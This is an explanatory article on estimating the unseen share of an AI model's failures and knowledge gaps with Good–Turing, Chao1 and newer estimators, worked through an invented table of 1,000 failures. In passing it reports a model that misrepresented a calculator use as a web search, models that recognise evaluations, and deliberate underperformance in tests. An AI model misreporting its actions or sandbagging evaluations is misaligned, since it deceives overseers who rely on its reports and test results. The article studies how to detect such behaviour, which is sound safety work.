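# Estimating the unseen share of a model's capabilities and knowledge gaps

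## What an unseen share is and how it can be estimated at all

An unseen share is the part of a population that a sample leaves out, such as the butterfly species a collector never caught or the faults in a program that no test run triggered. Ecologists, linguists and software testers have long estimated such shares from the sample itself, and in the last few years researchers have begun to do the same for AI models.

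After testers have run a model on thousands of tasks and recorded its failures, someone must estimate how much they missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can fix or plan for known failures, such as a coding agent that leaks a secret key or deletes a database. Failures that have not surfaced yet are harder to deal with, because further testing takes time and money and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

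Naturalists faced the same problem first. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts how Alexander Corbet returned in the early 1940s from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second expedition would find. Corbet had only his own catch to work from, just as a tester has only the failures already recorded.

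### An invented sample of 1,000 failures

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over text. The model answers a prompt by sampling, which means drawing an answer at random from that distribution. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless answer on one try and a bad one on the next.

Suppose testers draw prompts at random from the ordinary use of such a model, generate an answer to each, and continue until they have recorded 1,000 failures. Each failure is a case, and the 1,000 cases are the sample. The testers then sort the cases into kinds of failure, such as "invented a citation" or "deleted a file the user needed", and find 60 kinds. Ecologists would call each kind a species.

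| Times a kind was seen | Number of kinds | Cases these kinds account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| more than 20 | 16 | 914 |
| Total | 60 | 1,000 |

The middle column holds the frequency counts. The number of kinds seen exactly once (singletons) is f1, and the number seen exactly twice (doubletons) is f2. Here f1 = 24 and f2 = 8. Of the 16 common kinds, 8 turned up an even number of times and 8 an odd number. This matters for one classical forecast, which alternately adds and subtracts the frequency counts.

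Sixteen kinds account for 91% of the failures in the sample, while the singletons make up 40% of the kinds and only 2.4% of the cases. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes, as an empirical postulate, that language models typically fail this way, with a small number of recurring patterns covering most failures. But Li and colleagues found failures in roughly 15% of 5,001 recorded coding-agent sessions, and their automated sorting divided those 750 or so failures into 538 kinds. The number of kinds may partly reflect how fine the sorting categories were. Even so, a tester can't assume that 16 kinds will cover nearly all failures.

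### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"How much did the tests miss?" can mean at least four things.

The unseen share can mean the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case belongs to a kind nobody has observed yet. Coverage is one minus the missing mass. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) illustrates the missing mass with an urn of coloured balls, where the chance that the next ball drawn has a new colour equals the share of balls whose colour is absent from the sample. The missing mass depends on the sample, and it falls as testing goes on. A second team that drew its own 1,000 failures would have a slightly different missing mass, which is why Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, treats it as a random variable.

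The size of the missing mass depends on the unit it is measured over. In the invented example, it is a chance per failure. If the model fails on one prompt in 50, a missing mass of 2% per failure is only 0.04% per prompt. Li and colleagues count per session, including successful sessions, so their missing mass starts near 0.15 (before testing begins, every failure is a new one) and falls slowly to below 0.1. They also concede that their method ignores how much harm a failure does. A trivial formatting slip and a wiped server count the same if they are equally likely, so a disastrous failure could remain unseen even when the missing mass is very small.

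The number of undiscovered kinds is different from the missing mass. Richness is the total number of kinds, observed and unobserved, so in the example the number of undiscovered kinds is the richness minus 60. A worked example by Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, shows that this number is only loosely related to the missing mass. They asked a language model 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States, and sorted the answers into six meanings. One meaning came up eight times, two came up twice and three came up once. For the exercise, they assumed a missing mass of 0.21, made up of 21 further meanings with a probability of 0.01 each. Three further meanings with a probability of 0.07 each would have given the same missing mass with a seventh as many undiscovered kinds.

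Eriksson distinguishes missing mass from richness by the length of Corbet's return trip. The missing mass is the chance that, if Corbet goes back and catches a single butterfly, it belongs to a new species. Richness is the total number of species he would find if he stayed forever. Real return trips fall between these extremes, so the useful forecast is how many new species he will find with a given amount of trapping. Eriksson contrasts "how much could one discover?" with "how much will we discover?" Statisticians have asked a similar question about the words Shakespeare knew but never used, an example that Cui (2026) presents alongside Fisher's missing species in *The Statistical Compass*.

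A tester may instead care about the rate of one named behaviour, such as giving usable instructions for making chlorine gas. If no test has shown it, the count is zero, and the question is how high the true rate could still be. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) distinguishes this problem from estimating the missing mass, which is a sum over everything unseen and may not reveal much about any single item in it.

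This third quantity is hard to estimate because tests are much smaller than deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer shows the behaviour, and finds that for many queries this is small but not zero. If the elicitation probability is 0.001, a tester who samples one answer will see nothing wrong 999 times in 1,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in much larger tests. The team at OpenAI replays the openings of real conversations to an unreleased model, and warns that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear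 in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it appears at all is a little under 10%.

Finally, there are abilities that no test looked for. For these, the question is whether the model can do something at all, given enough elicitation (the use of prompting, tools or training to make a model show what it can do), rather than how often it does it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a clean record of any length is almost no evidence that it lacks it, because a capable model that rarely shows the ability would produce nearly the same record. In the picture of the urn, an ability that none of the test prompts calls for is a colour that nobody put in, so the missing mass can be zero even if the model has the ability.

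### Why near misses carry information

A sample contains evidence about what it left out, provided the cases are random draws. Some arithmetic on the invented example shows how.

A kind of failure that makes up one failure in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 failures, a 37% chance of appearing once and an 18% chance of appearing twice. A kind that makes up one failure in 20 will appear about 50 times and is almost never missed. Singletons and doubletons, the kinds seen once or twice, are therefore mostly so rare that they could easily have been missed, and where there are many of them, other kinds of similar rarity probably were missed. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) call such rarely seen items "near misses" in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, where they repeatedly ask language models to name mathematical theorems and count which ones come up.

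The number of undiscovered kinds is harder to estimate. If the 24 singletons all came from kinds that each make up one failure in 1,000, it would take about 65 such kinds to yield 24 singletons on average, and another 24 of the 65 would not turn up. If each kind instead made up one failure in 10,000, it would take about 265 kinds to yield 24 singletons, and 240 would not turn up. The number of undiscovered kinds differs by a factor of ten, but together they make up 2.4% of failures in both cases. The singleton count therefore gives a much better estimate of the missing mass than of the number of undiscovered kinds, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass relies on this.

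Doubletons help to tell the two stocks apart. The stock of 65 would yield about 12 of them and the stock of 265 about one, while the table has 8. Chao1, an estimator of richness from ecology, uses doubletons in this way. But neither singletons nor doubletons help to estimate the number of extremely rare kinds. If we added a thousand kinds that each make up one failure in a million, the table would gain one singleton on average. The missing mass would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, while the number of undiscovered kinds would rise by almost a thousand.

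Software testing gives some evidence that near misses are this informative outside a made-up stock. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed that almost all information about undiscovered program behaviour lies in the rare behaviour already discovered. One of his examples is a week-long run of a fuzzer, a program that feeds masses of generated inputs to other software, on a library for reading images. The kinds were the paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had turned up once and 70 twice. After 24 hours, those counts had fallen to 95 and 42. Discovery slowed as the near misses became fewer. The fuzzer found about 150 new paths in the second 12 hours, but only about 300 more in the next six days. This fuzzer favours inputs that have led somewhere new, so its inputs are not independent draws, and the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

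Estimates from small samples are much less reliable. In the question about oil producers, with three singletons among 15 answers, one singleton more or less changes f1 by a third, compared with about 4% in the invented sample. Vipulanandan and colleagues call estimates from such small samples fragile, and propose a correction that pulls them towards a neutral middle value when singletons dominate.

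### Three settings

For rarely seen facts, the sample is the model's training text. A kind is a fact, such as one person's birthday, and a case is a training example that states it. Birthdays are a useful example because no one can work out the date from the name, so a model has little basis for an answer if its training text stated the date once or never. Its answer may then be a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

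For rare failures, each kind is a failure mode and each case is a recorded failure, as in the invented sample. Some of these records come from red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail or cause harm. Red-teamers follow up whatever works, so their finds are not random draws. The conversations that Williams and colleagues replay are closer to random draws. They estimate the rates of 20 named misbehaviours and separately audit the answers for new ones. Across the releases they studied, they know of one significant new kind in ordinary chat traffic, which they call calculator hacking. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They applied the audit in hindsight, and it would have caught this behaviour before release.

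Dangerous capabilities that no test has covered fit the scheme worst. The kinds would be capabilities, such as breaking into a company network or guiding someone through the synthesis of a nerve agent, and the cases would be test tasks on which the model showed one. Testers write those tasks for capabilities they have already thought of, so nothing turns up by chance, and a capability seen only once was not nearly missed the way a butterfly species caught only once was. Models can also often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional tests and about 5% of those from real conversations. Kaur points out that a model can underperform on purpose in an evaluation it detects.

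## Deciding what counts as one kind and how cases are drawn

Compiling the invented table of 1,000 failures required deciding which records describe the same failure and how to draw the prompts. Both decisions can change the estimates a lot, and a reader who has only the frequency counts can rarely reconstruct either.

### Checking and sorting the records

Sorting begins with checking that each record belongs in the sample. Li and colleagues, who had models name mathematical theorems, tried two rules. The strict rule kept an item only if its name in the reference source contained the word "theorem", while the loose rule also accepted lemmas, laws, conjectures and the like. Switching from the strict rule to the loose one raised the estimated total for GPT-4o from 1,189 to 2,410 but lowered it for DeepSeek-V3 from 241 to 203. The drop can't be right, because the loose rule accepts everything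 the strict rule does. It occurred because the estimate depends on the pattern of rare and common finds, which the extra items changed.

The next step is to decide which records belong together. Exact matching works for dates or error codes, but it would treat "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras" as two kinds. Database identifiers avoid this problem where a catalogue already exists. Li and colleagues, for instance, matched disease names and their synonyms to entries in the Human Disease Ontology. But a catalogue has no entry for a failure mode that nobody has come across, so it is poorly suited to sorting the cases that matter here.

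One method for free text turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. It treats two records as the same kind if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. Another method has a model judge whether two records are the same kind. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) describes a common rule for this, which puts two answers in the same class if each implies the other. People can judge too, but 1,000 records make 499,500 pairs, so in practice they check a fraction of the automated judgments.

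All these methods require deciding how fine the kinds should be. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, collected short instructions that might improve a model's performance when added to a prompt, with 180 draws for each task. They grouped the instructions by word overlap, the number of words two instructions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. With the overlap threshold for grouping set at a half, nearly every instruction was its own kind, and the estimated chance that the next one would be new stayed near 100%, so the supply looked endless. With the threshold at a quarter, the same draws for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, gave an estimated total of about 191 kinds, and the supply looked nearly used up.

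The formulas can also break down at the extremes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a simple Good–Turing coverage estimate of the number of meanings is undefined when every answer has its own class, and equals the observed number when no class appears exactly once. No threshold for grouping cases is correct in itself. For a developer, it probably makes sense to count two failures as one kind if a single repair would remove both.

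### Why sorting errors fall on the singletons

The Chao1 estimate of the total number of kinds is the number observed plus f1² / (2 × f2). For the invented sample, this gives 60 + 576/16 = 96. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is f1 divided by the number of cases, or 2.4%. A few misfiled records change both figures:

| How the testers sorted the 1,000 records | Kinds seen | f1 | f2 | Missing mass | Chao1 total |
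|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 60 | 24 | 8 | 2.4% | 96 |
| Ten paraphrases of common failures counted as new kinds | 70 | 34 | 8 | 3.4% | 142 |
| Eight true singletons merged into common kinds | 52 | 16 | 8 | 1.6% | 68 |
| One doubleton split into two singletons | 61 | 26 | 7 | 2.6% | 109 |

The ten paraphrases are only 1% of the records, but they double the estimated number of undiscovered kinds, from 36 to 72. The eight mistaken mergers cut the estimate to 16.

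Sorting errors affect the singleton count most because a record that the sorter fails to match becomes a kind of its own. The kind it should have joined drops from, say, 50 records to 49, which changes neither f1 nor f2. Any of the 914 records of common failures could be missorted this way, and there are only 24 true singletons. If a sorter mistakes 1% of all records for new kinds, the estimated missing mass can't fall much below 1%, however long testing goes on.

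Mistaken mergers are harder to catch. A tester can reread 34 singletons in an afternoon and compare each with the known kinds. But eight singletons merged into common kinds are scattered among 922 records, and a random check of 100 of those records would find fewer than one of the eight on average. Mergers are also more dangerous because they make testing look more complete than it is. A model judge that tends to file strange failures under familiar headings would make this mistake repeatedly.

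Singletons also distort comparisons between two sets of findings. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) compares the considerations a model names in advance as decisive with those extracted from repeated runs. Many considerations matched no others, and a group with one member can't be shared by both sets, so the raw overlap depended partly on group sizes. The paper therefore compares the observed overlap with the overlap that remains after shuffling the set labels while keeping the groups fixed. Two red teams comparing their findings would face the same problem.

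### False singletons in microbial ecology

Microbial ecologists often identify organisms from DNA sequences, and an error in reading a sequence can look like a new organism. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, note that singletons can make up more than 60% of the taxa in a sample. Their remedy is to discard the observed singleton count and estimate it from the numbers of kinds seen two, three and four times:

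estimated f1 = 2f2² / (3f3) + 2f2 × [f2 / (3f3) − f3 / (4f4)]

The first term is a rough lower bound on the expected number of singletons, and the second estimates how far that bound falls short. The formula assumes that f2, f3 and f4 are reliable. That is plausible if errors are scattered, because a false doubleton occurs only when two errors produce the same false organism.

Chiu and Chao applied the formula to viral DNA from pig faeces. The sample had 8,025 singletons and 605 doubletons among 9,988 sequences. The formula reduced the singleton count to 2,831, which lowered the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 taxa to 10,261. They also simulated communities of 2,000 species in which one sequence in ten was misread as a new species. The corrected counts were close to the true ones, but too low in small samples from very uneven communities. The simulations also suggest that a singleton count that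 keeps rising as the sample grows is inflated by errors, because the number of true singletons eventually falls.

The correction is less useful for small samples of failures. In the invented table, f2 = 8, f3 = 5 and f4 = 4, so the formula gives about 12 singletons even if all 24 are real. If one fewer kind had been seen three times, it would give about 17. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights*, an insect study that used the method, adjusted it because sparse data occasionally produced negative results.

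Other corrections can give very different results. For the pig sample, Chiu and Chao report that two earlier methods gave 1,990 and 846,113 taxa. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) presents another estimator that ignores the observed singletons, and suggests also using it to check how much a richness estimate depends on them. The check seems the safer use for testers, who can reread their singletons.

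Data-cleaning software can also change which kinds are counted without the analyst noticing. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* warns that DADA2 removes singletons, while Deblur, another common program for cleaning sequence data, keeps them. If a program removes every singleton, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero whatever the sample contained.

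### Independent draws from one fixed distribution

Good–Turing and Chao1 treat the cases as independent draws from one fixed distribution, which means that each kind has the same chance of turning up on every draw, regardless of what earlier draws produced. For a language model, the distribution depends on the whole setup, including the mix of prompts, the model version, the system prompt, the tools, and the sampling settings.

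Li and colleagues measured the effect of some of these choices. Clearer instructions, longer lists per query and a higher temperature, which gives unlikely words a better chance, all raised both the number of theorems observed and the estimated total. Nucleus sampling lowered both. It keeps only the most likely next words, up to a combined probability of 0.9 in their tests, so some answers become impossible. At a temperature of zero, a model in principle gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. A thousand repetitions would then yield one kind, no singletons and an estimated missing mass of zero.

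A large sample of prompts can also represent a very small population. *KinyaMed* (2026) builds all 17,942 rows of its evaluation set from nine sentences by varying the frame around them. More rows of this sort would show how a model handles further variations on those nine sentences. It is more useful to know how the model would handle other sentences, and for that the sample size is closer to nine than to 17,942.

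Cases can depend on one another even when nobody follows up earlier finds the way red-teamers do. An agent that misreads a file early in a session may repeat the mistake for an hour. If every failure in the invented sample appeared in the log twice, the table would have no singletons, and the estimated missing mass would drop to zero even though nobody had learned anything new.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, give an example in which the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is far too low. Suppose a process repeats its current kind with a probability of three-quarters at each step, and otherwise picks at random from a stock of equally likely kinds. If the stock is much larger than the sample, the missing mass is at least 75% on average, because the sample has touched only a small part of the stock. The Good–Turing estimate averages at most 25%, because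 a case can be a singleton only if it differs from the one before it. A longer run doesn't help as long as the stock remains much larger than the sample.

The estimate can still work when draws depend on one another. Chandra, Thangaraj and Rajaraman (2024), in *How Good Is Good-Turing for Markov Samples?*, studied Markov chains, sequences in which each draw depends only on the one before. The error depends heavily on how quickly the influence of earlier draws fades. For a simple class of chains, they measure this with the spectral gap, β, which is 1 for independent draws and close to 0 when the influence fades very slowly. With n draws, the best achievable worst-case squared error for this class lies between constant multiples of 1/(nβ) and 1/(nβ⁵). For a fixed β, the error therefore still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for independent draws, but it is larger when β is small. At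 β = 0.5, dependence multiplies the lower bound by 2 and the upper bound by 32. In simulations where β shrank as fast as 1/n, the error stopped falling as n grew.

They also built chains from the word sequences in five *New York Times* articles and three chapters of *Great Expectations*. On samples from these chains, the error of the Good–Turing estimate fell as the samples grew from 100 to 6,400 words. This is encouraging for text, but the samples came from simplified models of the articles and chapters. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* had earlier tested Good–Turing predictions for unseen word sequences on a million words of real text. It found that the predictions were not exactly right and suggested dependence between successive sequences as the reason.

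Pananjady and colleagues propose ignoring nearby cases when calculating f1. Ordinarily, a case counts towards f1 if no other case matches it. In their version, it counts if no case outside a surrounding window matches it, so a failure that repeats only within one short burst still counts. The window must be somewhat longer than the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the process's state no longer depends on where it started. Dividing the number of cases by the mixing time gives the effective sample size, so 10,000 steps with a mixing time of 50 are equivalent to about 200 independent draws. Shuffling the records does not replace this correction. Spangher and colleagues, whose instructions arrived in batches, averaged their curves over 150 random orderings and acknowledge that this did not make the draws independent.

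### One kind per case or several

Each case in the invented sample has one kind of failure. This fits a test in which each prompt starts a fresh conversation and the answer contains at most one failure, but not a long coding session in which an agent makes up a function, deletes a file and then lies about both.

For such data, Eriksson recommends a model that treats days of trapping as independent, rather than single specimens. This is more plausible because butterflies of one species tend to turn up together, as do species that like the same surroundings. Each day then yields a set of kinds, which biologists call incidence data. Repeats within a set can be dropped because they don't affect when a new kind turns up. Some aren't real repeats anyway, as when several divers report the same fish.

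Suppose the 1,000 failures came from 400 sessions, and an agent hit one rare bug three times in a single session. The bug adds nothing to f1 if we count failures, because it was seen three times, but it is a singleton if we count sessions. The number of kinds found in exactly one session, divided by 400, estimates the expected number of new kinds in the next session. It does not estimate the chance of finding any new kind, since one session can contain several.

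Li and colleagues asked for 20 theorems in each of 30,000 queries and treated each theorem listed as a separate observation. But a model that has just named the Pythagorean theorem is unlikely to name it again in the same list, so the theorems in a list are not independent, and each query should count as one observation.

Counting by session does not help if too much depends on a single draw. Eriksson imagines all the animals living in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. No forecast is possible then, so many of his results for incidence data assume a limit on how many kinds one draw can contain. A model that behaves well until a rare trigger and then misbehaves in 50 different ways would present the same problem.

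### What a report of such an estimate must state

- The rule for accepting a record and the rule for grouping records, including any threshold or judge model, and whether the testers fixed them before they saw the counts.
- The estimate under a finer and a coarser grouping.
- The number of cases and the values of f1 to f4, with the number of singletons that a person reread and the number that turned out to be misfiled.
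- The source and mix of the prompts, the model version, its instructions and tools, and the sampling settings.
- The unit assumed to be independent (answer, query or session), how many of these units there were, and whether the missing mass is per failure, per prompt or per session.
- Any change that the testers made to their prompts or methods because of what they had already found.

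## Estimating the chance that the next case is of a new kind

Once testers have sorted the 1,000 failures by kind, they can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. To do this, they can treat one of the failures they already have as if it came next.

Suppose they set aside each of the 1,000 failures in turn and compare it with the other 999. The failure set aside is of a new kind only if it is a singleton, which happens 24 times. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind is therefore f1/n, which is 24/1,000 or 2.4% here.

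I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, so statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate. In *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017) describe it as a jackknife, a method that leaves out one observation at a time. One of their examples is a code-breaker who has seen some cipher keys and wants to know how likely the next key is to differ from them. Software testers use the same estimate to judge whether further testing is worthwhile.

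Because the draws are independent, each of the 1,000 failures was equally likely to come last. On average, f1/n therefore equals the missing mass of a sample with one fewer case. The full sample has a slightly lower missing mass, because its last case may have been of a new kind.

The testers can use doubletons to estimate this difference, which is small. If they set aside a case from a doubleton, its kind appears once among the other 999. There are 16 such cases, so the singleton kinds together have a probability of about 1.6%, although they make up 2.4% of the sample. (The observed shares of rare kinds are generally too high, since a rare kind enters the table only if it happens to turn up.) On average, f1/n is too high by 1.6% divided by 1,000, or 0.0016 percentage points.

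In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme extend this correction to an exact series. The expected missing mass is

f1/n − f2/C(n,2) + f3/C(n,3) − …

plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Here f1, f2 and so on are averages over many samples, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. With the observed counts, the series lowers the estimate from 2.4% to 2.3984%. Its theoretical importance is greater than its practical effect. It shows that the average missing mass depends almost entirely on the expected frequency counts, and that the number of undiscovered kinds adds almost nothing.

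### How far off the estimate can be

Chance causes much larger errors. Another 1,000 failures might contain 19 singletons or 30. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large samples the mean squared error is approximately

(1/n) × [2f2/n + (f1/n) × (1 − f1/n)]

The counts in this expression are again averages, but the observed counts can reasonably replace them. For the invented sample, the square root of the expression is 0.6 percentage points. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the missing mass has about a 95% chance of lying between 1.2% and 3.6%.

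A developer who has to defend a safety claim may want a limit that doesn't rest on approximations. Kalai and colleagues, who use the missing mass of training facts to study hallucination, derive one from earlier results. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N cases differs from the missing mass by at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

At 95% confidence, γ is 0.05, and 1,000 cases give a margin of 16.1 percentage points. The testers can claim only that the missing mass is below 18.5%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 failures.

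The bound holds for any distribution because no single case, and no single kind, can have much effect. Replacing one case changes f1 by at most 2, since it takes one record away from one kind and adds one to another. A large swing in f1 would therefore need many coincidences at once, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how likely that is. This part of the argument adds 9.4 points to the margin.

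The missing mass itself contributes another 6.6 points. It stays close to its average because common kinds are almost never missing, and a missing rare kind adds little to it. A kind that makes up 1% of failures would add a full point to the missing mass, but the chance that it is absent from 1,000 failures is about 1 in 23,000. The last 0.1 points allow for the average gap between the estimate and the missing mass. None of these steps uses the number of kinds or their probabilities, but all assume independent draws.

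The bound is very loose for the invented sample. It allows for every replacement to change f1 by 2, but most of the 1,000 records are common failures, and swapping one common failure for another leaves f1 unchanged. Ben-Hamou and colleagues prove bounds that also hold for any distribution but become tighter when few kinds are rare. Their formulas give an upper limit of about 8.5% instead of 18.5%, but this limit is not guaranteed because it uses the observed counts in place of the expected ones.

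Rajaraman and colleagues also calculate that the worst-case mean squared error of Good–Turing for a sample of n cases is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. They obtain the lower figure from a population of equally likely kinds, with about 1.17 kinds for every case in the sample. For 1,000 cases, the typical error in the worst case is about 2.5 percentage points.

No other estimator can bring the worst case below 0.25/n. To prove this, Rajaraman and colleagues consider one common kind alongside so many rare ones that hardly any appear twice. The missing mass is then almost exactly the combined share of the rare kinds, and estimating it is as hard as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. Acharya, Bao, Kang and Sun improved the known bounds in 2018, in work cited by *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of knowledge discovery through AI.

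| Cases | Guaranteed margin at 95% confidence | Typical worst-case error of Good–Turing | Limit no estimator can beat in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.7 points | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

These errors shrink steadily as the sample grows, but the missing mass shrinks too, so the error falls much more slowly as a proportion of it. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) examines populations in which the frequencies of the kinds follow a power law. Good–Turing's proportional error then shrinks at the best possible rate, but this is only n^(−α/2), where n is the sample size and α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when there are more rare kinds. Ben-Hamou and colleagues estimate α as the number of singletons divided by the number of kinds observed, which is 24/60, or 0.4, for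 the invented sample. If the sample's failures follow a power law, halving the proportional error would take 32 times as many failures.

For a sample of this size, sorting errors can change the estimate more than chance does. The ten misfiled paraphrases added one point to the estimate, while the typical chance error is 0.6 points. Spangher and colleagues group by word overlap, which leaves some paraphrases unmerged, so they present their Good–Turing curves as upper bounds on novelty.

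### Newer estimators

Dropping the tiny remainder from Lee and Böhme's series gives an estimator with almost no bias. In their experiments it had about the same mean squared error as Good–Turing, because nearly all the error came from chance variation. They therefore looked for formulas that vary less. Many combinations of expected counts, including counts from only the first part of the sample, also equal the expected missing mass, and each suggests a different estimator. A genetic algorithm starts from the simplest combination, alters it at random and keeps the versions with the lowest predicted error. To predict the error, it reconstructs a rough distribution from the sample, using Good–Turing and Chao's estimate of the number of undiscovered kinds.

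Lee and Böhme tested the method on six distributions with 200 kinds each. Its average squared error was 74% of Good–Turing's with 100 cases, 77% with 200 and 84% with 400, so the typical error was about 8% to 14% lower. Its squared error was higher than Good–Turing's in only one of the 18 comparisons, by 3%, with 100 cases from the most skewed distribution. Lee and Böhme suggest that the reconstructed distribution was less accurate there because more kinds were missing from the sample. Each search took about seven minutes. An estimator found for one distribution could do badly on another.

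In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) concentrate on much smaller samples. Their method starts with a guess at the missing mass and an estimate of the number of undiscovered kinds. It scales down the observed shares to make room for the guess and divides the guess equally among the undiscovered kinds. It then calculates the average missing mass that samples of the same size would leave in this reconstructed population, and adjusts the guess until the guess and the result agree.

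In simulations with 10 cases and up to 50 kinds, the method did best when there were more kinds than cases. Its typical error was 16.4 points for equally likely kinds, compared with 20.4 for Good–Turing, and 15.5 points for a mildly skewed distribution, compared with 21.4. When there were at least as many cases as kinds, its gain over Good–Turing was usually under a point, and an estimator by Painsky that combines singletons and doubletons generally did better than both.

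Vipulanandan and colleagues ran 360 experiments with 25 to 1,000 cases. Their correction pulls estimates towards 50% when singletons dominate. It multiplies the log-odds of the Good–Turing estimate by α/(1 + α), where α = 100 × e^(−F) and F is the share of the observed kinds' total probability that belongs to singletons. (This α is unrelated to the power law.) Because F lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier can't fall below 0.973, so an estimate of 20% can rise to 20.6% at most.

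Because the correction is so small, the results were close. On populations where a kind's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the new method's score, which combines the average error with its spread, was better by about 0.001 with 25 to 200 cases and worse by about 0.001 with 500 and 1,000. It did somewhat better on word counts from Google's book corpus, where rare words are especially numerous. In the question about oil producers, with an assumed missing mass of 21%, Good–Turing gave 20.0% and the corrected estimate was 20.4%.

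Testers with 1,000 failures of 60 kinds have little reason to replace f1/n with another estimator. Other estimators improve on it most when there are fewer cases than kinds, which can easily happen when someone asks a model the same question ten times.

### Repeated answers to one question

To check whether a model is making up an answer, researchers often sample several answers to the same question and group them by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a common procedure, which compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Each answer is a case and each meaning is a kind, so the missing mass is the chance that the next answer will have a new meaning. The usual warning sign is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings.

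People typically sample about ten answers per question, because generating and comparing them takes time. With ten answers, the guaranteed margin of error is more than 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. The estimate itself is typically off by around 20 points, but it may still be useful for ranking many questions by how much the model's answers vary.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, use the estimate to decide how long to keep asking the model and how far to trust its answers. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the model never produced the right answer, no selection from its answers can contain it, so their method, CPQ, adds a label for "everything else". A set with this label always counts as containing the right answer but is of little use, so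 the aim is to include the label as rarely as possible.

CPQ samples answers one at a time. After t answers, it estimates that one more will reduce the missing mass by 2f2/t², and it stops when this gain falls below a threshold that keeps the average number of queries within budget. The gain is the same quantity as the bias of Good–Turing, which was 0.0016 points in the invented sample, because both measure what one more case reveals. If every answer so far has a different meaning, there are no doubletons, so the estimated gain is zero even if the missing mass is high. More questioning would probably just produce more new answers.

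The method then scores each observed meaning by its estimated probability, and "everything else" by the estimated missing mass. Questions with known answers determine the cut-off for including them. Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with two earlier methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, at the same average number of queries:

| Task | Target for containing the right answer | Sets with "everything else": CPQ | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
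|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming geometric shapes | 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Working out dates | 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

The advantage is large on the first two tasks, though the arithmetic figure for CPQ varied by about 14 points between random splits of the data. The earlier methods had no "everything else" label until Noorani and colleagues added one for the comparison. The models were Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, which are far weaker than current models.

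Other researchers use the missing mass to correct the number of meanings observed. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes a baseline for detecting hallucinations that divides this number by the estimated coverage. For the question about oil producers, this gives 6/0.8, or 7.5 meanings, although the exercise assumed 27. The formula in effect assumes that undiscovered meanings are as probable, on average, as the observed ones, so it misses most of a long tail of rare answers.

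SHADE, the method in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, tries to recover some of that tail. It estimates the missing mass with a generalised Good–Turing formula that gives singletons less weight and adds a term for doubletons:

(f1/n) × (1 − 2.08/n^0.7) + 4.1 × f2/n^1.7

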